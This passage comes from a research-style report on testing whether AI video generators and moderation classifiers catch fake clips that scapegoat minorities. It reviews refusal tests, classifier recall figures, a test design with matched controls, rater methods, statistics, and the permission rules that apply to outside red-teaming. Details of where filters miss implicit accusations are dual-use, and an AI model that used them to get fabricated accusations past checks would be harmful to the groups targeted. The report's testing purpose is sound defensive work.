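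That 91% is encouraging, but we can't learn much from it about scapegoating. Nearly half the harmful videos contained violence, pornography or frightening material, and only 15% were discriminatory. The "implicit" category mainly covered videos with bad social values, such as one that makes light of abandoning a pregnant partner.

Jokes make detection harder, which matters for clips like the London one. *Harm or Humor* (2026) reports that, in a test of harmful humour, GPT-5-Pro scored 73.8% on explicit cases but 61.2% on implicit ones. Models generally did best in English, and most did much worse in Arabic. The newer Gemini 3 Pro scored slightly lower on videos than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

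### Tests of video generators

The tests above cover finished videos, but a generator can also refuse to make one. AILuminate isn't much help in measuring these refusals. MLCommons' *Expanding AILuminate* describes research on prompts that combine text and images, with a pilot set of over 7,000, but the tested model still answers in text. A company could do well on such a benchmark even if nobody had tested its video generator.

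The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, ran a more direct test. Between 11 August and 6 October 2025, its analysts gave the same 50 prompts to four video generators. Sora 2 refused 30 of them, Google's Veo 3 refused 10, Hedra's Character-3 refused two, and the older Sora 1 refused none, according to ADL's *Innovative AI Video Generators Produce Antisemitic, Hateful and Violent Outputs*.

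The prompts mostly concerned antisemitism, extremist groups and mass shooters rather than welfare fraud. Every prompt contained a term extremists use or referred to a symbol or person linked to them. A generator could have caught many of these prompts with an up-to-date list of names and phrases. Such a list wouldn't catch a request for clip A that used only ordinary words. Generators would therefore probably refuse requests for scapegoating media less often than they refused these prompts.

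One of the prompts came fairly close to scapegoating. It asked for a visibly Jewish man acting out a conspiracy theory about Jews, so it combined an invented person with an invented wrong. All four generators, including Sora 2, made the video. Sora 2 refused a prompt that showed a Jewish man as a monster, but the other three accepted it. These results are consistent with a filter that recognises dehumanising images more easily than false accusations, though two prompts can't establish this.

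Sora 2's lead also calls for some caution. ADL had shared prompts with OpenAI after testing Sora earlier in the year, and Sora 2 refused several of them. OpenAI may have fixed the general problem or only those examples, and a test that reuses the prompts can't show which. ADL also reports no results for harmless prompts, so its figures don't show how often Sora 2 would refuse a request for a legitimate documentary about antisemitism.

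Hedra's generator accepted 48 of the 50 prompts, even though the company's policy forbids verifiably false content meant to discredit "individuals, groups, entities, or institutions", which would cover clip B rather well. This is a good reason not to judge a company by its written rules.

A generator can also add a stereotype that the prompt didn't ask for. Ekō, a campaign group that targets corporations, set up teenage accounts on Sora 2 and made 22 harmful videos. Some showed Black boys as armed or aggressive even though the prompts didn't mention race, according to Ekō's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 exposes teens to violent, racist, and harmful content* (2025). A prompt check can't catch this, because the group isn't in the prompt. A prompt for "a person who sells food stamps" could produce clip A or clip C, depending on the model's tendencies.

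Ekō doesn't report how many videos it made to find these, or how often the armed boys were white. Repeating a neutral prompt many times and counting who appears would be a fairer measure. Ekō also found racist and antisemitic videos in the feed that Sora recommended to the teenage accounts, including one of Orthodox Jews fighting over money, so those videos had passed whatever checks OpenAI applied before recommending them.

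### How filters handle finished images

The most detailed recent test of moderation tools uses still images. In *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026) had a language model turn news captions into harmful prompts and gave these to five freely available image generators. Eight people then rated a sample of 1,500 images, including some made from the original, harmless captions. The researchers compared those ratings with results from three moderation tools: OpenAI's, Amazon's Rekognition and Google's ShieldGemma.

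| Share of harmful images caught (recall) | Violence | Hate speech | Stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 68.6% | 4.3% | 8.2% |
| Rekognition | 63.4% | 6.8% | 0% |
| ShieldGemma | 37.2% | 56.0% | 31.7% |

When ShieldGemma was tested for stereotypes, only about 10% of the images it flagged contained one. Roughly 12% of all the images did, so picking images at random would have worked about as well. For hate speech, about 22% of its flags were correct. Rekognition raised no false alarms for hate speech but caught very little of it.

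The tools probably struggle mainly because they lack a relevant category. Neither OpenAI's tool nor ShieldGemma has one for hate or stereotypes in images, so Giakoumoglou and colleagues had to use each tool's highest score in any category. In effect, they tested whether filters for content such as violence or sex also flag racist images, and found that they mostly don't. They suggest that training the tools on real photographs is part of the problem. That may contribute, but OpenAI's tool caught over two-thirds of the violent images, which were just as artificial.

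A new category wouldn't fully solve the problem, because the human raters also agreed much less about stereotypes and hate speech than about violence. They split over a picture of a rally with British flags, for example. All eight raters were Greek, and a British or Somali group might have split differently. The stereotype category also isn't limited to ethnic stereotypes, and its published example prompts caricature American politicians. The low scores are therefore good evidence that these tools miss stereotypes in general, but weaker evidence that they miss images accusing a minority of fraud.

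### Classifiers that read a policy

A company that uses an ordinary classifier has to collect new examples and retrain it whenever the rules change. A policy-reading classifier takes the written rule as part of its input. A developer could paste in the four conditions from the definition of scapegoating media, attach a transcript and a description of the woman, and ask whether clip A meets them. *Classification is a RAG problem* (2025) describes this as replacing "is this hate speech?" with "does this violate the hate speech policy?" Its system looks up the relevant passages of a policy and could change which groups it protected without retraining. If Meta used such a system, it could edit a sentence of its policy to start protecting migrants from accusations of theft.

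OpenAI released a classifier of this kind, gpt-oss-safeguard, in October 2025. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends it for nuanced subjects, for risks with too few examples to train on, and for cases where explaining a decision matters more than making it quickly. All three apply to scapegoating media. But the model accepts only text, so another system would first have to describe the video. If that description left out the woman's ethnicity, the classifier would have the same problem as a transcript filter.

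OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a main test in which each model applied several policies to a piece of text at once and got credit only if it was right about every one. The larger version of gpt-oss-safeguard scored 46.3%, compared with 32.5% for the general model it was based on and 52.2% for an internal OpenAI model. The test is strict, so these models may be quite accurate on any single policy. The gain over the general model came from training it to apply rules, with the rules themselves unchanged.

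To find out whether a better rule helps by itself, researchers must change only the model's instructions. Wang and colleagues came close by testing each model twice, once without guidance and once with a written list of harm categories. The table shows the share of harmful silent videos each model detected.

| Model | Discrimination, without list | Discrimination, with list | All categories, without list | All categories, with list |
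|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.5% | 31.4% | 17.9% | 44.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.3% | 20.0% | 20.7% | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.3% | 4.7% | 11.2% | 14.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 2.7% | 2.0% | 15.1% | 16.5% |
| InternVL3-78B | 0.4% | 0.6% | 1.9% | 1.4% |

A written rule can help a lot, but only if the model is good enough to use it. Gemini detected more than three times as much discrimination with the list, without flagging more harmless videos, but it still missed over two-thirds of the discriminatory ones. Results for Qwen and InternVL, two open models, barely changed. The list covered eight broad categories, and a rule that specifically described fake confessions by invented people might work better on clip A.

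Training on examples worked much better. The researchers trained several models on their videos, along with written explanations of how the harm arises. Detection by the strongest models rose by over 60 percentage points, without more mistakes on harmless videos. Part of that gain could come from the models learning the style of the videos, since the same system generated the training and test material. But OpenAI similarly found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform its own gpt-oss-safeguard.

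Other researchers try to get the benefit of examples without retraining the classifier. *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough* (2026) adds a learned "playbook", which gives more detailed guidance on what counts as hate speech, to a short official policy. Even with the playbook, its system scored 68% at sorting posts into hateful, offensive and normal, and had a false positive rate for hate of about 17% on posts about particular groups. The playbook also covers self-reference. Hate-speech rules often exempt people talking about their own group, which is sensible when the speaker is real, but the invented speaker in clip A could also benefit from that exemption.

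*Case as Judge* (2026) describes a system that stores past decisions in an editable library, finds those most similar to a new post, and counts their outcomes as votes on the new decision. A platform could add the Oversight Board's rulings on the riot images and the fake councillor so that similar posts would be treated similarly. This might suit scapegoating media better than a long rule, because moderators often find it easier to recognise a case than to define it. But clips A and C are nearly identical, and D may also look much like A, so the system could easily retrieve the wrong precedent unless it weighted small differences heavily.

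It's also uncertain whether a model will follow a rule that conflicts with what it learned in training. *Alignment Inertia* (2026) tests this by giving models different moderation policies for hate speech. The permissive policy removes only explicit dehumanisation, so it would remove only E of the five clips. The restrictive policy removes anything that might be disrespectful to a person or group, and includes the instruction "When in doubt, remove." It would probably catch B and might catch A. But truth isn't a criterion in either policy, so the restrictive one could also remove D, or an ordinary news report about the convictions in Minnesota.

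Another obstacle is that gpt-oss-safeguard, according to OpenAI, takes too much time and computing power to run easily on everything posted to a platform. For its own internal version, OpenAI uses smaller, faster classifiers to choose which content to examine. If those classifiers look for slurs, threats and gore, they will miss clip A, and it will never reach the model that could have applied a better rule.

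## How would one build a test for it?

ADL's finding that Sora 2 refused 30 of 50 prompts describes only one stage. It doesn't show whether OpenAI's rules covered the other 20, or whether a platform's filter would have caught the resulting videos. To find out where clip A gets through, a policy team has to keep three questions apart:

1. Does the written policy cover the item?
2. Does the generator refuse to make it?
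3. Does a classifier flag the finished clip?

If the policy doesn't cover clip A, the company has to change the policy, because a better classifier would only enforce the existing one more accurately. If the policy does cover it and the generator still makes the clip, the company has to fix its checks.

### Running the three tests

The policy test needs the fewest resources, just people and a document. At least three reviewers watch the clip, read the published policy, and either name the clause the clip breaks or report that none fits. They work separately and don't know what the generator or classifier did. If they disagree, the team records the item as "arguable" and doesn't push them towards a verdict. The team should also keep a dated copy of the policy, because companies revise them.

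For the generator test, the team writes its requests in plain language, as an ordinary user would, without tricks to get around the filters. Each prompt needs several runs because the same request can produce a different video, or a refusal, the next time. For example, *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora* (2026) compared how Sora depicted men and women by running five prompts six times each, which gave 30 videos per group. The researchers typed every prompt by hand because Sora had no public API at the time.

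The team should record each outcome, not only refusals, because the system might reject the request, block the finished video, or make a changed version, such as one in which the woman never mentions selling anything. A changed version shouldn't count as producing clip A. The team should also include some prompts that don't mention ethnicity, to check for stereotypes that the generator adds, and shuffle all the prompts. A company might tighten its checks on an account after several suspicious requests, so if all the minority prompts came first, the majority ones might face a stricter filter.

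The classifier test needs a fixed set of finished clips from a source other than the system under test. If the team used only clips made with Veo, it would be testing Google's filters on videos that had already passed them. Freely available generators avoid this problem. The classifier should also get the picture, the sound and the caption, or as many of them as it accepts. *AssurAI* (2025), a Korean safety dataset, judged videos from Google's Veo 2 by a single representative frame. One frame might be enough to detect gore, but it would miss everything the woman in clip A says.

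### The grid

The team can build its items by combining four features:

| Feature | Values |
|---|---|
| Group | Six local minorities, the ethnic majority and the religious majority |
| Alleged wrong | Benefit fraud, theft, violence, spreading disease, electoral fraud |
| Explicitness | An invented individual's "I", an ambiguous "we", an explicit "they all do it" |
| Context | No caption, a neutral caption, a caption that ties the clip to breaking news |

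The list includes these wrongs because companies treat them differently. For example, Meta's rules are stricter about violence than about theft, and a false confession to electoral fraud might break an election rule no matter who makes it. Spreading disease often isn't a crime, but people blamed minorities for it during the pandemic.

These values give 8 × 5 × 3 × 3 = 360 combinations. Each needs at least three versions, with different faces and wording, so that one odd-looking face doesn't decide the result. That makes 1,080 items, but items that differ only in their captions can share footage, so the team needs only 360 videos. At 15 seconds each, they would total an hour and a half. A smaller team could start with four groups and two wrongs, which needs 72 videos.

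A grid like this works only for accusations that make sense about any group. The "Rail Jihad" conspiracy theory doesn't fit because it is specifically about Muslims. Dropping such cases would remove some of the worst real material, so they belong in a separate list that the team doesn't use for comparing groups.

The team also can't just translate the scripts for another country. A German viewer may not know what food stamps are, and people in Delhi may not associate a surname with a minority the way people in Minneapolis do.

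### One row in full

A row covers one minority and one wrong. Here is the row for benefit fraud:

| Clip | Explicitness | Context | Does it meet the definition of scapegoating media? | What the clip helps to detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: invented minority woman confesses | "We" | None | Yes, if "we" means her ethnic group | Whether a check catches an accusation without a slur |
| B: A with a caption | "They all do it" | Caption | Yes | Whether a check uses the caption |
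| C: A with a majority speaker | "We" | None | Probably not | Whether the group on screen changes the result |
| D: accurate reconstruction | One real offender | AI label | No | Whether a check blocks true reports |
| E: A with overt hate | Slur and dehumanising comparison | None | Yes | Whether a check works at all |

It makes sense to run E first. If a classifier misses E, its result on A says little about scapegoating in particular.

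The test should pair B with a companion clip in which the reporter says "they all do it" aloud. If a classifier flags the companion but passes B, it probably isn't using the caption.

Clip D is true and labelled, while clip A is neither, so if a filter blocks A and allows D, the team can't tell which difference mattered. The team therefore also needs to test a labelled version of A and an unlabelled version of D. If the filter allows both labelled clips and blocks both unlabelled ones, it is responding to the label, not to whether the accusation is true.

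### What each control detects

A matched control should differ from its partner in only one feature. For the group swap, the team keeps the script, street and reporter the same and changes the speaker's group. Editing the original video is better than generating a second from scratch, because a new video could also change the speaker's age, clothes or tone of voice.

B is a better starting point for testing unequal protection than the obvious swap between A and C. A company could reasonably treat A and C differently, because C probably isn't scapegoating media. If the team puts "they all do it" under C as well, B and C both contain an explicit accusation against a whole ethnic group, and a policy that protects every ethnicity should cover both. A filter that blocks only one of them protects one group more than the other. The grid also has to include majority groups. Without them, the team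 could compare minorities with each other but couldn't detect a filter that misses attacks on white people, or one that catches only those.

Another control removes the accusation. The same woman stands on the same sidewalk and tells the reporter that she renewed her benefit card this morning. If a classifier flags this clip too, it is reacting to a minority woman talking about welfare. This is a realistic worry. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) audited five commercial moderation services with over five million queries and found that they often relied on words such as "black" to predict hate speech, while missing implicit hate that named no group.

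The two controls work best together. Suppose a classifier flags A and passes C. It may have detected that A accuses a minority, or it may flag any minority face in an interview about benefits. The clip without the accusation shows which explanation is right.

The remaining controls look for overblocking, which means removing things that people should be able to post:

- **Accurate reporting:** clip D, and a plain news report about the same conviction.
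- **Satire:** a labelled sketch that makes fun of the stereotype, in which a reporter keeps looking for a welfare cheat and finds only people doing their shopping.
- **Fiction:** a scene from a labelled drama in which a character with a name and a story sells her benefits.
- **Counter-speech:** a fact-checker who plays part of clip A and explains that it is fake.

Satirical examples are the hardest of these to build fairly, because the London clip is also satire and arguably attacks minorities. The team needs some sketches that mock the prejudice and some that rely on it. A policy that exempts satire may allow both, so the team has to use the policy test to settle the right answer for each sketch before scoring a filter.

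Counter-speech, such as a fact-check, is difficult for a different reason. It contains the violating footage, so a filter that compares uploads with known files would block it along with the original.

### HateCheck and its successors

Most of these ideas come from work on text. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) borrows a method from software engineering, in which testers check one function of a program at a time. The researchers reviewed earlier studies and interviewed 21 people from 16 British, German and American organisations that deal with online hate. They chose 29 functions from an initial list of 59. Eighteen test different kinds of hate, such as threats, slurs and implicit insults. The other 11 test harmless sentences that resemble hateful ones, as "I love immigrants" resembles "I hate immigrants".

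The researchers made most of the test sentences from templates, filling a gap in each template with the names of seven groups in turn, including women, Muslims and immigrants. Five people then labelled every sentence. The researchers removed any sentence that fewer than four of the five labelled as intended, along with others from the same templates, which left 3,728 sentences.

The results showed why a test needs harmless sentences as controls. Perspective, a moderation tool from Google's Jigsaw unit, flagged 89.5% of the hateful sentences but passed only 48.2% of the harmless ones. It passed just 3.8% of sentences that rejected hate, such as "No Muslim deserves to die", and 15.6% of those that quoted a hateful statement to condemn it. A rival, SiftNinja, passed 86.6% of the harmless sentences but caught only 9% of the hateful ones. Accuracy could also depend on which group a sentence named.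 One research model was right about 35% of the time on sentences about women, and about 70% of the time on the same sentences about each of the other groups.

These tools are now old, but the design still works. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended it to ten languages.

The closest multimodal successor is *FBHM* (Bhaskar, Rizwan and colleagues, 2026), a set of 5,000 memes. The researchers started with about 800 candidate templates and kept 500 they judged would work for all their targets. They made ten versions of each, changing only the target. The targets include white people and men as well as Muslims, Jews, Black people and immigrants. The memes cover 25 functions, including visual metaphors, sarcasm and counter-speech.

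General AI models did badly. GPT-5-mini scored 74 out of 100 on an older benchmark of hateful memes but 50 on this one, using a measure that weights hateful and harmless memes equally. Bhaskar and colleagues describe scores in this range as close to random guessing. They also found that every model they examined for errors tended to flag counter-speech, apparently because it contained hateful words beside a group's name. Larger or newer models may do better.

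Neither test would work for clip A without changes. FBHM uses still images with English text, so none of its examples depend on what a person says aloud. HateCheck deliberately leaves out cases without a clear answer, including humour. That makes its scores easy to interpret, but the same rule would exclude clip A, because people disagree about it.

For FBHM, two experts independently checked the labels of the 500 original memes, but Bhaskar and colleagues report no such check on the 5,000 versions. It's fairly safe to assume that a slur-like insult stays hateful when the target changes, but the team can't assume this for A and C, where the effect of changing the group is what they want to know. People have to label each version separately.

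The best solution is probably to build two sets of clips. One has clips with clear answers, such as E and the clip without an accusation, and the team can score filters on it in the usual way. For the other, which has contested clips such as A, the team reports how people's judgments were divided.

### What to ask the people who label the clips

"Is this hateful?" is a poor question for clip A, because it combines several judgments. Narrower questions, based on the working definition, would show where people part ways:

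1. Which group, if any, does the person on screen seem to belong to?
2. What has someone done wrong, if anything, and who did it?
3. Does the clip suggest this about nobody else, some of the group, most of it or all of it?
4. Would you take this for real footage?
5. How harmful do you find it, and how harmful would others find it?

Every question needs an "unsure" option. The first two should be open-ended, because a list of ethnic groups and crimes would reveal what the test is about. For the same reason, nobody should see both A and C. The team should ask the questions about a clip without its caption, then again with it, to measure what the caption changes.

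The fifth question comes from *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025), a study in which 637 people rated AI-generated images. They tended to rate harm to others higher than harm to themselves. The ratings also varied modestly by ethnicity. If you picked one Black and one white rater at random, the Black rater would give the higher score for personal harm about 57% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

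Members of the groups shown should be among the raters. For *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025), three members of the targeted group and three outsiders labelled each of 6,822 posts. The two groups disagreed on 27.5% of them. Outsiders more often saw harm where members saw none than the reverse, especially in posts about women, Jews and LGBTQ+ people. For posts about Asians, they more often missed harm that members saw. *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (2024) found that people do tend to be more sensitive to hate against their own group, but that the tendency is mild and far from universal.

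Suvarna and colleagues treat the members' labels as correct. That makes sense for asking whether a post is insulting or threatening to them, but it works less well for the third and fourth questions, because a fake confession also does harm through what outsiders come to believe. If most white viewers take "we" to mean all Somalis, the confession does that harm even if Somali viewers know better. The team should therefore report both sets of answers rather than treat one set as correct for every question.

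### Measuring disagreement without erasing it

A common measure of agreement is Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha, a measure of agreement among raters, is 1 if everyone agrees and 0 if they agree no more than they would by chance. In ModelCitizens, alpha ranged from 0.30 to 0.47 depending on the group discussed, and agreement in the study by Rastogi and colleagues was 0.24. HateCheck reached 0.93 on a similar measure, but it deliberately used sentences with obvious answers.

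A low alpha can mean that raters were careless, that the question was confusing, or that people sincerely disagree. To tell these apart, the team can include attention checks and show each rater some of the same clips again a day later. Raters who contradict themselves aren't expressing a different perspective, but if they are consistent with themselves and still disagree with each other, the disagreement is probably sincere.

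The next step is to check whether raters disagree along group lines. Rastogi and colleagues divided the agreement within each group by its agreement with everyone else. A ratio above 1 means members agree with each other more than with outsiders. The ratio was 1.12 for Black raters overall and nearly 1.4 for the youngest Black raters, so the overall figure alone would have partly hidden the stronger pattern among the youngest.

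The published results should include the raw answers. Suppose nine of ten Somali raters think clip A accuses Somalis in general, and three of ten other raters agree. A majority vote gives "yes" by 12 to 8, which hides the disagreement between the two groups. With only three raters in each group, one unusual person could reverse a group's majority. Contested clips need closer to the 20 to 30 raters per image that Rastogi and colleagues used, while three or four are enough for clip E. At $22.50 per person, their panel cost about $14,000, which is affordable for a large AI company.

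Two fact-checkers, not the raters, should decide whether the accusations in Clip D and in any caption about a real case are true. They should work independently of each other, using court records and without knowing how the filters responded. They should separate charges from convictions, note any appeal, and date their findings, because a conviction can be overturned after the test. They should also check that no invented person resembles a real one closely enough to risk a libel claim like the one in the Artemus Jones case.

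### Keeping the clips from doing harm

A good test set contains convincing propaganda, so the team should keep it on restricted storage, log who opens it, and publish only some of the prompts and clips. Bhaskar and colleagues planned to give their memes only to vetted researchers who agree not to pass them on. Holding back some items also helps because a company that has seen every clip can fix how its system handles those clips and nothing else.

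The test files should carry an invisible watermark so that somebody can identify a leaked copy. A visible "TEST" stamp would be safer, but it could change how a classifier responds. The team could stamp every copy except the ones it sends to the classifier.

Nobody should post clip A publicly to see whether a platform removes it, because strangers would watch it, some would believe it, and copies could outlast the experiment. A platform can run the clips through its own systems without showing them to users. Outsiders can use the moderation tools companies offer developers, though these may differ from what the platform itself uses.

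Raters need protection too, especially those who watch fake members of their own group confess to crimes. Rastogi and colleagues first showed only the text prompt and let people choose whether to see the image. Raters should be free to stop at any time without losing pay. Because a fake can keep influencing people who know it is fake, the team should tell raters at the end which clips were invented and give them the facts about benefit fraud.

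### Getting permission

A team inside an AI company can test freely, but outsiders may break the company's rules by testing. OpenAI's usage policy forbids "unsolicited safety testing". It also allows "model evaluation and benchmarking", but in a section about training other models, so this permission probably doesn't override the ban. Outside testers would be wise to get written approval first. The policy also restricts using OpenAI's outputs to train competing models, which could be a problem for anyone who later wants to train a classifier on the test clips.

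Anthropic requires prior authorisation to bypass its safeguards, and its examples of bypassing include "instructing the model to produce harmful outputs", so even a plain request for clip A's script might count. Google treats attempts to get around its safety protections as violations and notifies users when it confirms one. It can make exceptions at its discretion, and these might cover scientific work.

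These obstacles aren't new. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* reports that none of seven leading developers offered comprehensive protection to outside testers. The underlying paper, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), found that existing protections mostly covered traditional security problems such as unauthorised account access, and didn't extend to tests that produce hate speech or misinformation. It also found that OpenAI's enforcement was often lax, but a research team can't rely on that when planning a test.

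In January 2026, HackerOne, a company that connects businesses with people who look for security flaws, introduced a voluntary agreement for AI testing (HackerOne, 2026). Businesses that adopt it promise not to sue good-faith researchers and to exempt them from some restrictive terms. It applies only to systems that the business owns or controls, so a promise from the maker of a video generator wouldn't cover tests on TikTok. According to *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* (Johnson, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control of outside testing. OpenAI chooses the members of its network of testers and has a separate application for researchers who study safety and misuse.

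If a company refuses permission, the team can still run the policy test, which requires no access to the company's systems. The team can also make the clips with a freely available generator and test classifiers that it can download and run.

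## How should the test results be read?

Suppose the team runs one filter on its finished clips and gets the results below. These results and all other figures for this filter are invented, but real results could easily look like this.

| Clips | Tested | Flagged | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overt hate, such as clip E | 200 | 184 | 92% | 87% to 95% |
| Scapegoating media, such as clips A and B | 200 | 58 | 29% | 23% to 36% |
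| Acceptable controls, such as clip D | 200 | 12 | 6% | 3% to 10% |

The team tested only some of the clips it could have made, so 29% is an estimate of how often the filter flags clips of this kind. If the team repeated the test many times with new clips and calculated a 95% confidence interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true rate. Smaller tests give less precise estimates. For example, ADL's 30 refusals out of 50 prompts are consistent with a true refusal rate from about 46% to 72%.

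These intervals come from Wilson's formula. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends it because the textbook formula usually makes intervals too narrow on small tests. The two formulas give nearly the same interval for 58 out of 200. But if only 25 of the scapegoating clips were about Roma and the filter flagged none of them, the textbook interval would run from 0% to 0%, as though the team could be certain that the filter never catches such clips. Wilson's interval would run from 0% to 13%.

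Both formulas assume that the clips are independent, which they aren't if the team made several versions of each script. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) found that intervals need a correction when many items share an author, and a shared script causes the same problem. Suppose the 200 clips came from 50 scripts with four versions each, and results for the same script have a correlation of 0.5. The clips then provide about as much information as 200 ÷ (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 80 independent clips, and the interval widens to roughly 20% to 40%.

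### The 63-point gap

The filter flags overt hate 63 percentage points more often than scapegoating media. The interval for that gap is about 55 to 70 points, so chance isn't a plausible explanation. But the team can't tell from the gap what to fix.

The 29% figure may not measure recall. Recall is the share of violating items that a filter flags, so it depends on what the policy prohibits. If the policy allows all 200 scapegoating clips, the 58 flags are false positives, and the correct result would have been no flags.

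If the policy does forbid the clips, the company may have set the filter's cut-off too high. Most filters give each item a score, and the company decides which scores count as a flag. For example, *Lost in Moderation*, the audit of commercial moderation services, found that on a set of mostly implicit hate, Perspective missed 75% of the hateful statements and wrongly flagged only 1.2% of the harmless ones. Yet it scored a randomly chosen hateful statement above a randomly chosen harmless one 83% of the time. A lower cut-off would have caught more hate but raised more false alarms. The team should try lowering the cut-off before anyone retrains the filter.

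The overt clips might also be easier to catch for reasons other than slurs. On a different set, of longer and more explicit comments, Perspective missed only 21% of the hate. Implicitness may not explain the whole gap, because the comments in the two sets also differ in length and origin, and all five services were more accurate on the longer ones. The invented test can avoid this problem if each overt clip adds a slur to a scapegoating clip, as E does to A.

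The filter flags 29% of scapegoating clips and 6% of acceptable controls, so it seems to detect something. But the 6% is an average over very different controls. If 40 of the 200 controls show minority people talking innocently about welfare, and 10 of the 12 false alarms are among them, then the filter flags a quarter of those harmless clips, nearly as often as it flags scapegoating. In that case, it may just be reacting to minorities and welfare appearing together.

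### Does the filter protect both groups?

To find out, the team takes 200 explicit accusations and makes two versions of each, which differ only in the group accused.

| | Flagged for group two | Not flagged for group two |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged for group one | 70 | 30 |
| Not flagged for group one | 12 | 88 |

The filter catches 100 (50%) of the clips about group one and 82 (41%) of those about group two. Because the clips come in pairs, the team can compare these rates with McNemar's test, which is more sensitive than a comparison that treats the clips as two unrelated samples. In that less sensitive comparison, the confidence intervals would overlap and the difference could look like chance.

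McNemar's test ignores the 158 pairs in which both versions got the same result. In the other 42, the filter flagged only one version. If it treated the groups equally, each of these pairs would be like a coin toss, and about 21 would go each way. The actual split was 30 to 12:

(30 − 12)² ÷ 42 ≈ 7.7

A fair coin would give a split at least this uneven about 0.8% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The size of the difference is less certain, with an estimate of 9 percentage points and an interval of about 3 to 15.

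It would be a mistake to report that the group changed the result in 42 of 200 pairs, or 21%, because AI models often contradict themselves even when nothing changes. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave a medical AI agent the same cases ten times under identical conditions, and two runs disagreed on a decision 8.7% of the time. Across six models the figure ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, so a 21% rate could be random variation alone.

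A low rate of disagreement wouldn't prove that the filter is fair either. Bellibatlu and colleagues show that a real effect adds only its square to the expected disagreement rate. If swapping the group raises the chance of a flag by 10 percentage points, the share of pairs that disagree rises by just one point. McNemar's test works better because noise should cause disagreements equally in both directions, while bias shouldn't. It can still miss biases that cancel out, such as when a filter protects group one better against accusations of theft and group two better against accusations of violence. The team should therefore also look at the results for each type of accusation separately.

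The 0.8% is also valid only if the team chose these two groups in advance. The full grid has eight groups, which makes 28 possible comparisons. If the team ran all 28 and reported the most uneven, a completely fair filter would produce a result this uneven roughly one time in five. The team can avoid this problem by naming the main comparison beforehand or applying a stricter standard to all of them. *SudoBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, ran 270 McNemar tests. In one family of scenarios, 26 results were significant before such a correction and 19 after it.

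The choice of clips to swap also matters. These clips made accusations that the policy forbids, so group one got better protection. If the clips had been harmless, the same numbers would mean that the filter censored material about group one more often. *Lost in Moderation* swapped groups only in 34 neutral pairs, because hateful pairs are much harder to construct. Its swaps can therefore reveal excessive flagging, but not whether a service protects two groups equally against accusations.

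### Rare clips and false alarms

Suppose the company improves the filter to 80% recall and a 1% false positive rate. That would be very good. For comparison, the best detector in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) caught about 68% of harmful sessions when set for a 1% false positive rate, and 79% when set for 5%.

The company runs the improved filter on a million requests, of which 1,000 are for scapegoating media. It correctly flags 800 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 999,000, which is 9,990. Its precision, the share of flags that are right, is therefore

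800 ÷ (800 + 9,990) ≈ 7%

This happens because acceptable requests outnumber scapegoating ones by 999 to 1, so a small error rate on the large group swamps a high success rate on the small one. Raising recall to 100% would lift precision only to about 9%. Reducing false positives helps far more:

| False positive rate | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,990 | 7% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 44% |
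| 0.01% | 100 | 89% |

This problem doesn't show in the test results because the test set contains as many scapegoating clips as controls. With overt hate excluded, the original filter made 58 correct flags and 12 wrong ones, a precision of 83%. With the same error rates on the million requests, its precision would be about 0.5%. That figure is probably too low, because the team chose controls that resemble scapegoating media, and the filter should wrongly flag ordinary requests less often. To find the real false positive rate, the company needs a random sample of ordinary requests. To be reasonably sure that the rate is below 0.1%, it would have to check about 3,000 acceptable requests and find no false positives.

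A company can make the same errors look rare or common by choosing what to divide them by. The improved filter wrongly flags 1% of all requests, but 93% of its flags are wrong. Meta reported that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content people produced on Facebook and Instagram in one quarter. For scale, 0.1% of 100 billion pieces would be 100 million. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives the more useful figure, a precision of about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. These are averages over many kinds of violation, so precision for hateful conduct could be much lower.

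A platform's labels can also be precise and still miss most of the posts they should cover. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) found that the social network's labels had a precision of 84% but a recall of only 22% on a random sample of posts. Precision for the label "intolerant" was 67%.

Recall is harder to measure than precision, as *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) explains. Reviewers can estimate precision by checking a sample of what the filter flagged, but to estimate recall they have to search for what it missed. If one post in 1,000 is scapegoating media, a random sample of 10,000 posts contains about ten. If the filter caught eight of those ten, the reviewers would have read 10,000 posts and would know only that the filter's recall is probably between 49% and 94%.

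### Blocking, labelling or human review

Automatic blocking is hard to justify at 7% precision, because the filter would block more than 12 acceptable requests for every scapegoating one. The mistakes would probably fall disproportionately on journalists, fraud-prevention trainers, satirists and people from minorities who make videos about their own lives. The company could still block the few requests with the highest scores if it measures precision for those separately.

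Labelling is less risky, but the risk depends on the label's wording. The company can put "AI-generated" on every clip without using the filter, because it is true of everything a video generator produces. The label "This clip makes a false claim about a group" is an accusation, and putting it on clip D would be wrong.

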